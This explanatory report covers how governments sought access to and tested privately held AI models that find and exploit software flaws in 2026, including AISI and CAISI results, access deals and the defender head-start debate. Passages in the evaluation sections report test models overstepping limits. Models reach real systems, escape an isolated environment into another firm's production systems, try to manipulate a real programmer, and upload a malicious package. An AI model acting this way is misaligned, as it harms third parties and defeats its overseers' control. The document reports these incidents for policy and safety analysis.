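# How governments respond to privately held AI models that can find and exploit software flaws

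## What these models can do and who controls them

A cyber-capable model is a general-purpose AI model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them with little human help. The same model also drafts letters and writes programs, and its skill at breaking into software comes from its skill at reading code. Private American companies built the strongest of these models and decide who may use them.

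Governments began responding in earnest after 7 April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Since then, governments have asked for access to such models, demanded faster fixes for software flaws, arranged voluntary testing and, in one case, stopped a model's distribution.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

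A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to take control of a machine or steal data. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, because a model can be better at one than the other and an attacker needs both. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before the software's maker has a patch, which is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw the developers did not know about, so the thousands of zero-days it counts were not necessarily used in attacks.

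One flaw Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being very hard to break. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

For 27 years, no one reported the flaw in OpenBSD to the people who maintain it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, the economist Mosk (2026) describes how the model finds flaws. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, picks out places where the code might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit. This used to take a skilled researcher weeks.

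The maintainers next have to establish that the reported flaw is real and how much damage it could do, since a report from a machine may well be wrong. A working exploit shortens this step a good deal, because a crash that the maintainers can reproduce is strong evidence of a flaw. Somebody then writes the fix, which must close the hole without breaking anything else. The models help with this step too. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that many organisations with access were using Mythos Preview to write patches.

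The maker then releases the patch, usually with a public notice that reaches attackers as well as customers. Mosk cites earlier research in which attacks on a flaw rose by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed, and work out how to exploit machines that still run the old version. A model that is good at writing exploits speeds up that work.

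Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. A hospital or a water company may have to test the new version and take a system out of service to install it. The models speed up discovery a great deal, validation and repair somewhat, and installation hardly at all. They also shorten the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw once its patch is public. Anthropic wrote in June that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck.

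### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to Mosk. Anthropic did not train the model to hack. In the weeks before the announcement, the company used it to search widely used software and reported serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched the FFmpeg and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

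Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos models for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the security software companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The others were Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Partners may run the models on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

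Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 per million it produced.

IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the programme. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations, again mostly unnamed, in over 15 countries. The expansion brought in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers compromised it. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access to the model.

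Companies controlled from China and Russia could not join at any point, under an exclusion that predates the model. Anthropic offers its services in neither country, and in September 2025 it extended the bar to companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky therefore had to defend their products with weaker tools. Anthropic also did not admit independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and are paid for each valid report, so they had to use weaker tools too.

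On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly stronger at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, and Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public with heavier safeguards. Glasswing had started as an emergency arrangement with a dozen large firms. In October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one of three tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, a standing scheme that security professionals apply to join.

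### What the spring and summer tests measured

Anthropic has a stake in how its model is judged, so the government tests are stronger evidence than the company's own account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran most of these tests.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Each exercise tests one skill, while a real intrusion combines many, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance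 to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The range was an easy target in important ways. AISI had built an attack route into it, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small and weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

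CAISI's most informative test is ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI rebuilt and ran itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the model receives a version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with a known vulnerability, along with the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker is in a similar position on the day a patch comes out. The test has 41 vulnerabilities and 16 levels of achievement, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of all available levels that the model reaches. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's strongest public model, scored 38.1. CAISI ran all three with the developers' outer safeguards off, so the scores measure what the models can do,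 not what a member of the public could get out of them.

On another CAISI test, a set of difficult capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 and Mythos Preview 65.6, a gap small enough to be noise. On AISI's expert exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, again within the margin of error, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Mythos Preview had a clear lead in writing exploits, but even there GPT-5.5 was not far behind the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested first.

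In June, Epoch AI tried to determine how much of the alarm was justified. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on discovery was much less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also just received a great deal of free computing to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The best test case is curl, a small and very heavily checked program for transferring data, because other AI tools had already been over its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability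 in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview was probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Four false alarms for one minor vulnerability is not obviously few, although curl's maintainers thought the number low.

### How far later models have gone

The April figures were soon out of date. By May Anthropic had given AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that the earlier version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10. The same post estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 AISI estimated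 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to measure it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that by late July the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and the strongest finished it six or seven times in ten.

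AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and this time AISI planted no route for the model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished; an equipment fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

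Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headlines, which cost about $50, was the best one. AISI was most struck that both models treated the network as an open research problem, building their own tools and trying out ideas, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

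Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several limits on the result: the safeguards were off, automated controls were running but no security team was watching, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The mistake matters a lot for judging whether the model could break in from outside, but less for a comparison with April, because The Last Ones also starts inside the network. Success rose sharply between the two tests, from three runs in ten on a weak network with a planted route to every completed run on a stronger network without one. AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is and has not yet run another company's models on it, so the test does not show whether OpenAI leads.

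There is less evidence from real attacks, and it has only recently begun to change. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that record numbers of patches had come without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were exploiting old, familiar weaknesses rather than inventing new attacks like Zero Energy. They used cheap models that anyone can download or access from illegal resellers.

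### What follows from private ownership

The company that trains a model learns what it can do before anyone else. Anthropic's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, while the public heard of it on 7 April. Anthropic says it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but the company itself made them public, using its own figures. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its internal scale, when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI had tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November, and published results supporting the rating two weeks after the launch.

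Government testers also depend on the developer to supply the model, choose the version and switch off the safeguards. AISI's figures for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones doubled between April and May because Anthropic sent a newer version under the same name. A government that had tested only the first version would have had out-of-date results within weeks and no way of knowing it.

The company also picks the users. Anthropic, rather than a public authority, chose the Glasswing partners and decided that a water utility should join in June and not in April. Its criteria look sensible, and an official list might not have been better, but a hospital group left off the list had nobody to appeal to. Governments were in much the same position. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union negotiated for weeks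 before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, in which it approves a small group of security users for a version of its model that refuses fewer requests.

The company can also switch the model off. The EU lost its offer within days, when a US export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the models down for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A government order prompted the shutdown, but it worked because one company ran the service from its own computers.

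Private ownership gives companies only limited control over these capabilities. Developers cannot cut off access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and these models trail closed ones by months. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of the Mythos class within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Developers also sometimes fail to contain their own models. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI's models escaped an environment the company believed was isolated and entered the production systems of another firm, Hugging Face.

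It matters who holds the best model, even if everybody will have something like it soon. A lead of a few months is long enough to search most of the world's important software for flaws, whether to fix them or exploit them, and the lead starts again with each new model. OpenAI's best model in July could not get into Zero Energy, but by November the company had two models that got in every time.

### Government actions, April to December 2026

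The entries for American orders in June follow Chatham House.

- **By 13 April:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warn the heads of large banks about Anthropic's model.
- **By 16 April:** The Bank of England says that it is testing the risks of AI to the financial system.
- **April:** AISI publishes its first results for Mythos Preview.
- **2 June:** President Trump, by executive order, asks developers to submit models for voluntary testing 30 days before general release.
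- **5 June:** The US administration tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products.
- **12 June:** The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- **June:** The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months.
- **26 June:** The US government lets Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies.
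- **Late June:** OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, reportedly at the US government's request.
- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on both Anthropic models.
- **8 July:** CAISI publishes the ExploitBench scores for Mythos Preview and its rivals.
- **23 July:** The two institutes publish a joint test of a Chinese open-weight model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
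- **21 September:** A senior NCSC official warns that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.
- **3 November:** The NCSC's annual report warns of an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.
- **24 November:** The NCSC reports a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI.
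- **1 December:** AISI publishes the Zero Energy results, and the British cyber agency calls on organisations to act in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

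## What governments mean when they ask for access

A government that asks for access to a cyber-capable model may want any of five things: information about the model, a chance to test it, permission to run it on its own software, use of it in intelligence or military operations, or a say over who else gets it. A company can grant one of these and refuse the rest. Public statements often don't make clear which kind of access is meant. In September the European Commission confirmed that an EU agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which configuration the agency was testing, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

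### Five kinds of access

In the most limited form of access, the company sends documents or holds a briefing but doesn't let officials use the model. Anthropic briefed the US Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps protect American civilian networks, before the April announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. A briefing gives officials time to prepare, but they learn only what the company has measured and is willing to share. A leaked briefing does limited harm unless it describes unfixed flaws.

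Evaluation access lets a government body run its own tests on a model, often with the safeguards off, to learn what the model can do. The company does not have to hand over the model's parameters, because the testers can send their problems to a model running on the company's computers. Thieves could still steal the test results, or use stolen login details from the testers to reach a version of the model that refuses very little.

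The tests can also do damage themselves. AISI made 122 test runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July, and its investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5, running without safety filters, tried to manipulate a real programmer outside the simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI responded by building live monitoring to block harmful actions and controls on when a model under test can reach the internet.

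Defensive-use access is permission to run the model on one's own code and networks. The user gets a list of flaws, often with draft patches, and learns more about its own systems than about the model. Until someone installs the fixes, a thief could use the list to break in. The user may also have to send sensitive code to a company abroad, which Indian officials objected to in the spring. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reports that they wanted Anthropic's models hosted in India, arguing that AI systems used in banking, telecoms and critical infrastructure cannot run on foreign-hosted computers.

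An intelligence agency or a military can point the same model at other people's systems. It can use the flaws and working exploits it finds against an adversary, which gives it a reason not to tell the software's maker about them. If the exploits leak, criminals get them too. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects the government's classified systems, was using Mythos Preview by late April. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported this but didn't say whether the NSA was using the model for spying or for protection.

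A government can have a say over who else gets the model without using the model itself. It needs the company's list of proposed users and some way to make its objections count. This gives it influence over how far the capability spreads and, if computing power is short, over whom the company serves first. The list also needs protecting, because attackers could use it to see whose accounts are worth stealing.

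### Britain and the American agencies

Of the governments outside the United States whose requests are on record, Britain's was the first to get evaluation access. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the job of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) as checking the model's abilities rather than judging Anthropic's motives. In April some prominent researchers doubted that the model, Mythos Preview, was anything special, and Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama". AISI and Anthropic already knew each other well. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development.

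That arrangement faltered on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, although comparable American organisations did get access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. OpenAI also supplied GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was limited to Anthropic.

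American civilian agencies mostly wanted access for defensive use, but the government was in a legal fight with the supplier, Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models in autonomous lethal weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to remove its tools within six months. A court blocked the Pentagon's measures in March, and agencies could keep using Anthropic's models while the case continued, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

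In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, wrote that the White House budget office was working on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version" of Mythos to agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Is Reportedly Ready to Drop Its Anthropic Beef* lists six departments that heard from him: Defense, Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, Justice and State. But the budget office's spokesperson then said it was not giving agencies access to anything, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB's examination of Mythos is 'not giving access to anything to agencies'* (2026).

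By June many agencies' technology chiefs were angry. In Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026), five people familiar with the matter complained about the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. One said many of the technology chiefs "are arbitrarily blocked" from using the models while private companies go ahead, and described a general ban on further dealings with Anthropic. Others mainly wanted to know how to use Mythos to scan their networks. Anthropic had provided some of this guidance in its own briefings in early May.

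These sources were anonymous and had a grievance. One of them also said that the cyber office had in some cases lobbied for wider access, and that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", since an agency still has to confirm each flaw and decide what to do about it. Some technology chiefs had stopped waiting and were asking suppliers for earlier warning of flaws and faster patches. The US government also tests models through CAISI and, since June, has asked developers for a 30-day preview, but neither arrangement helps an agency that wants to scan its own network.

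### The White House objection in April

While civilian agencies waited, Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120 organisations. On 29 April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the plan. Officials said that wider access would increase the risk of misuse, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the model down for the government.

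The worry about misuse had some basis, because every new member brings more staff and more accounts that somebody could steal or abuse. According to The Next Web, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic announced the programme. But that happened when the list was at its shortest, so it is better evidence about Anthropic's security than about the right number of members. Keeping 70 companies out also means that flaws the model could have found stay in their software. The objection became public through an anonymous official rather than a published assessment, and it is hard to know how much weight the White House gave to those flaws, if any.

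The argument about computing power was about who would get priority. A model runs on a limited stock of processors, so heavy use by some customers can leave less for others. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new supply deals would take time to help. The NSA, an intelligence agency, was one of the users whose service might suffer. The White House was therefore asking Anthropic to withhold defensive tools from other companies partly to protect the government's own use.

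Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), adding that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more parties. Outsiders could not check who was right, but any shortage seems not to have been severe, because on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. Anthropic said that it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. The White House had either dropped its objection or gained enough influence over the list to accept a longer one.

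### Japan, India and the European Union

Foreign governments therefore had to persuade two parties, and Japan went straight to the American government. On 12 May, officials from Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo. The American side indicated it would "positively consider" letting them use Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bessent told the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, the same day that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would have access to Mythos within about two weeks.

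Japan's deal for access involved the US government as well as Anthropic. Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), the record of her announcement on 2 June, is the clearest official account of how such a deal came about. Katayama said that her ministry and the US Treasury had agreed on Japan's participation some time before, but that she had waited to speak about it to match Anthropic's timing. She imagined that the Americans had had to settle difficult questions about classified information, defence and the access already disclosed for the Five Eyes countries. She described Anthropic as a private business "at least in principle", but said the American government was leading its dealings.

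Japan was given access to Anthropic's Mythos for defensive use, and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Katayama said that outside contractors would do much of the practical work, because banks rarely write all their own code, and that the Japanese government was paying nothing. She would not name the banks involved or say how many there were. The government did not disclose whether companies in other critical sectors, such as electricity and water, could use Mythos, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

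Washington already had influence over Anthropic when Japan struck its deal, a month before the export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The White House had opposed one expansion on security grounds, US intelligence agencies were using the model, and Anthropic was trying to repair relations with the administration while fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic therefore had good reason to ask before giving the model to a foreign government, whether or not a law required it. The June order then made Washington's consent a legal matter. Even after the Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access to Mythos with the government, according to Chatham House.

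India's first requests came from businesses. By 17 April, the payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, compared the new threat to the threat of war, and by the end of the month her government was talking to both Washington and Anthropic. Officials said they would raise national concerns and the protection of critical infrastructure but would not represent private firms, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors*.

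Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a list of countries in the June expansion, which the Financial Times got from a person familiar with the matter. The list includes India, but it is unclear whether any of the three payment companies got access. A month later, the Indian government was still asking for Mythos 5, and the IT ministry had started checking critical code with other companies' models instead, according to Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026).

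The European Union waited longest for access. By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without result. OpenAI was offering its GPT-5.5-Cyber model, with briefings from its engineers, to European businesses, governments and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), suggested that Anthropic may have been cautious because AISI had a proven record as a tester, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

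Commission officials then went to San Francisco for talks, which were expected on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not start at once because the two sides had yet to agree on terms. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU also had to set up a secure way of using the model first. They were still working on it when the export order shut ENISA out. Some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept access to Mythos Preview throughout, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*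 (2026).

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after it was offered access. It got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence.

ENISA's terms are for defensive use, while the AI Office supervises powerful models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The Next Web's treatment of this as an early example of European regulators examining such models under the Act is therefore doubtful. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also separates defensive use from supervision. It proposes a secure platform, due by the end of 2026, where operators of critical infrastructure can try out models for defence.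 A separate body to evaluate the models' risks is not due until 2027.

The plan includes a "blueprint" for access, also due by the end of 2026. The Commission complained that companies do not explain how they choose their trusted partners, and the blueprint is to set out criteria for European organisations. It is also to cover what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission chose to make the blueprint guidance, so it will not oblige any company to grant access.

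The table gives the last reported position for each government, with the month of the latest report on what it lacked.

| Government | Had received | Still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Evaluation access for AISI to Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
| European Union | Defensive-use access for ENISA to Mythos 5; access to GPT-6 Astra for testing | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
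| Japan | Defensive-use access for the government and some financial institutions to Mythos Preview; access to GPT-5.5 | Confirmed access for other critical sectors (June) |
| India | A reported place in the June expansion of Glasswing | Mythos 5 (July) |
| United States | Mythos Preview for the NSA; Mythos 5 for selected agencies from 26 June | Access or guidance for many civilian agencies (early June) |

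### The case for government access

Most arguments for letting governments in rest on three premises:

1. The state answers for public safety, including the safety of banks, hospitals and power grids.
2. It cannot judge a risk that it cannot test.
3. The companies' own reports are not enough to go on.

If all three premises hold, governments should have evaluation access. The premises do not justify giving the model to an intelligence agency or letting officials veto other users. The justification for defensive-use access is simpler. The state runs a lot of flawed software.

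The state is responsible for public safety, but it may also want to break into other people's computers. An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can have it fixed, which protects the public, or keep it for spying, which leaves the public exposed. In a single objection in April, the White House raised concerns about both misuse by others and having enough capacity for itself. A government can reduce the conflict by giving evaluation access to a civilian body and limiting what that body may do, as ENISA's terms do, but outsiders will still find it hard to check whether the findings stay within that body. Each additional body with a login also creates another place from which access can leak, and a state that takes public safety seriously has to weigh that risk against its own request.

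A state can sometimes judge a model it cannot test. The Commission had not tested Mythos when it wrote its action plan in July, so it sensibly relied on AISI's published research to show how fast these models were improving. AISI needed five months and outside help to build its hardest test, while the AI Office, according to The Next Web, began enforcing the AI Act with a team of 36. A government with few specialists would probably learn more from reading AISI's results than from running hurried tests, and it would avoid incidents like those of July.

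A government can learn little about its own weak points from another country's tests, however. Katayama noted that Japanese companies use on-premises systems relatively heavily. A British test of a simulated company network cannot show which flaws a Japanese bank has. To find them, somebody has to run a model on the bank's software, which requires defensive-use access and staff who can deal with the findings.

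The premise that company reports are not enough on their own held up well in 2026. In April outsiders had no good way to check what Anthropic had said about its model. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the launch "very much a PR play" while agreeing with the people who were alarmed by it. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. AISI's tests answered part of the question and largely bore out Anthropic's claims. Companies do publish unflattering findings, as Anthropic did in September when it disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a test. But a company decides what to investigate and when to publish, and it can gain from making a model look powerful or from making it look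 safe.

Most countries could reasonably rely on a few good institutes for independent tests instead of running their own, but only if those institutes get the models. When AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1, every country that relies on its results also lost out. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, according to The Next Web. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects more models to be withheld, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Mythos 5.1 may turn out to be an exception, and OpenAI has kept supplying AISI with models. If withholding becomes routine, allies will have to rely on tests by American bodies, and the US government will decide how much of CAISI's findings they see.

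## Does giving defenders the model first make software safer?

Governments and companies want defensive-use access because they expect to benefit from having the model before attackers do. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing for the same reason. A company that searches its own code with a better tool than attackers have can fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

### The argument for a head start

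Giving defenders the model first makes software safer only if four things are true. Companies with the model must find flaws sooner than they would have without it. They must fix those flaws, and their customers must install the fixes. Attackers must gain less from the published details than defenders gain from the fixes. Attackers must also lack a comparable model for long enough that the fixes reach the machines people use.

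*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theory paper, explains why giving both sides the model on the same day would favour attackers. A defender has to build and test a patch, while an attacker only needs a working exploit. Suppose an attacker needs 40 days to find a flaw and write an exploit. The software's maker needs 20 days to find the flaw and write a patch, and another 15 to test the patch and get it installed, so the maker finishes five days ahead. If both get a model that makes finding flaws and writing code ten times faster, the attacker needs four days and the maker 17, because the model doesn't speed up testing or installation. If the maker gets the model two weeks before the attacker, it finishes a day ahead.

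The paper models the AI company as a player that moves first, deciding who gets the model and when. Giving defenders the model early was the company's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases. That percentage is weak evidence because it depends on estimates from language models rather than measurements. The point about testing and installation doesn't depend on this figure.

### How Mosk measured the effect

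The best evidence on the head start is Mosk's study of the first six months of Glasswing. Mosk used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something with the change in a group that did not. A simple count of flaws before and after April could not have separated Glasswing's effect from that of other AI tools, which were improving over the same months.

Suppose Firm A gets the model and goes from publishing 20 flaws a month to 50. Firm B doesn't get it and goes from 10 to 15, a 50% increase. If Firm A's output had also risen by 50%, it would have published 30. The method attributes the increase from 30 to 50, about 67%, to the model.

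Mosk's main regression does the same thing for many firms at once:

log(1 + N) = firm constant + month constant + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, and access is 1 if the firm has the model and 0 if it doesn't. The firm constant removes lasting differences between firms, and the month constant removes anything that affected all firms equally that month. β is the extra growth in N at firms with access.

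Thirteen firms in the study had access to the model: the twelve launch partners starting in April and IBM starting in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, because Anthropic's ban denied them access for the whole period. Mosk also compared the thirteen with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and five banks. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June.

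The study covers 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. Most come from the CVE list, the international register that gives each published vulnerability an identifier, with additions from China's national database. Mosk used security notices, bug bounty records and code changes to work out who found the flaws, and could identify a finder for 73% of the CVE-listed flaws. The dates of known attacks come from the catalogues of CISA and the security company VulnCheck.

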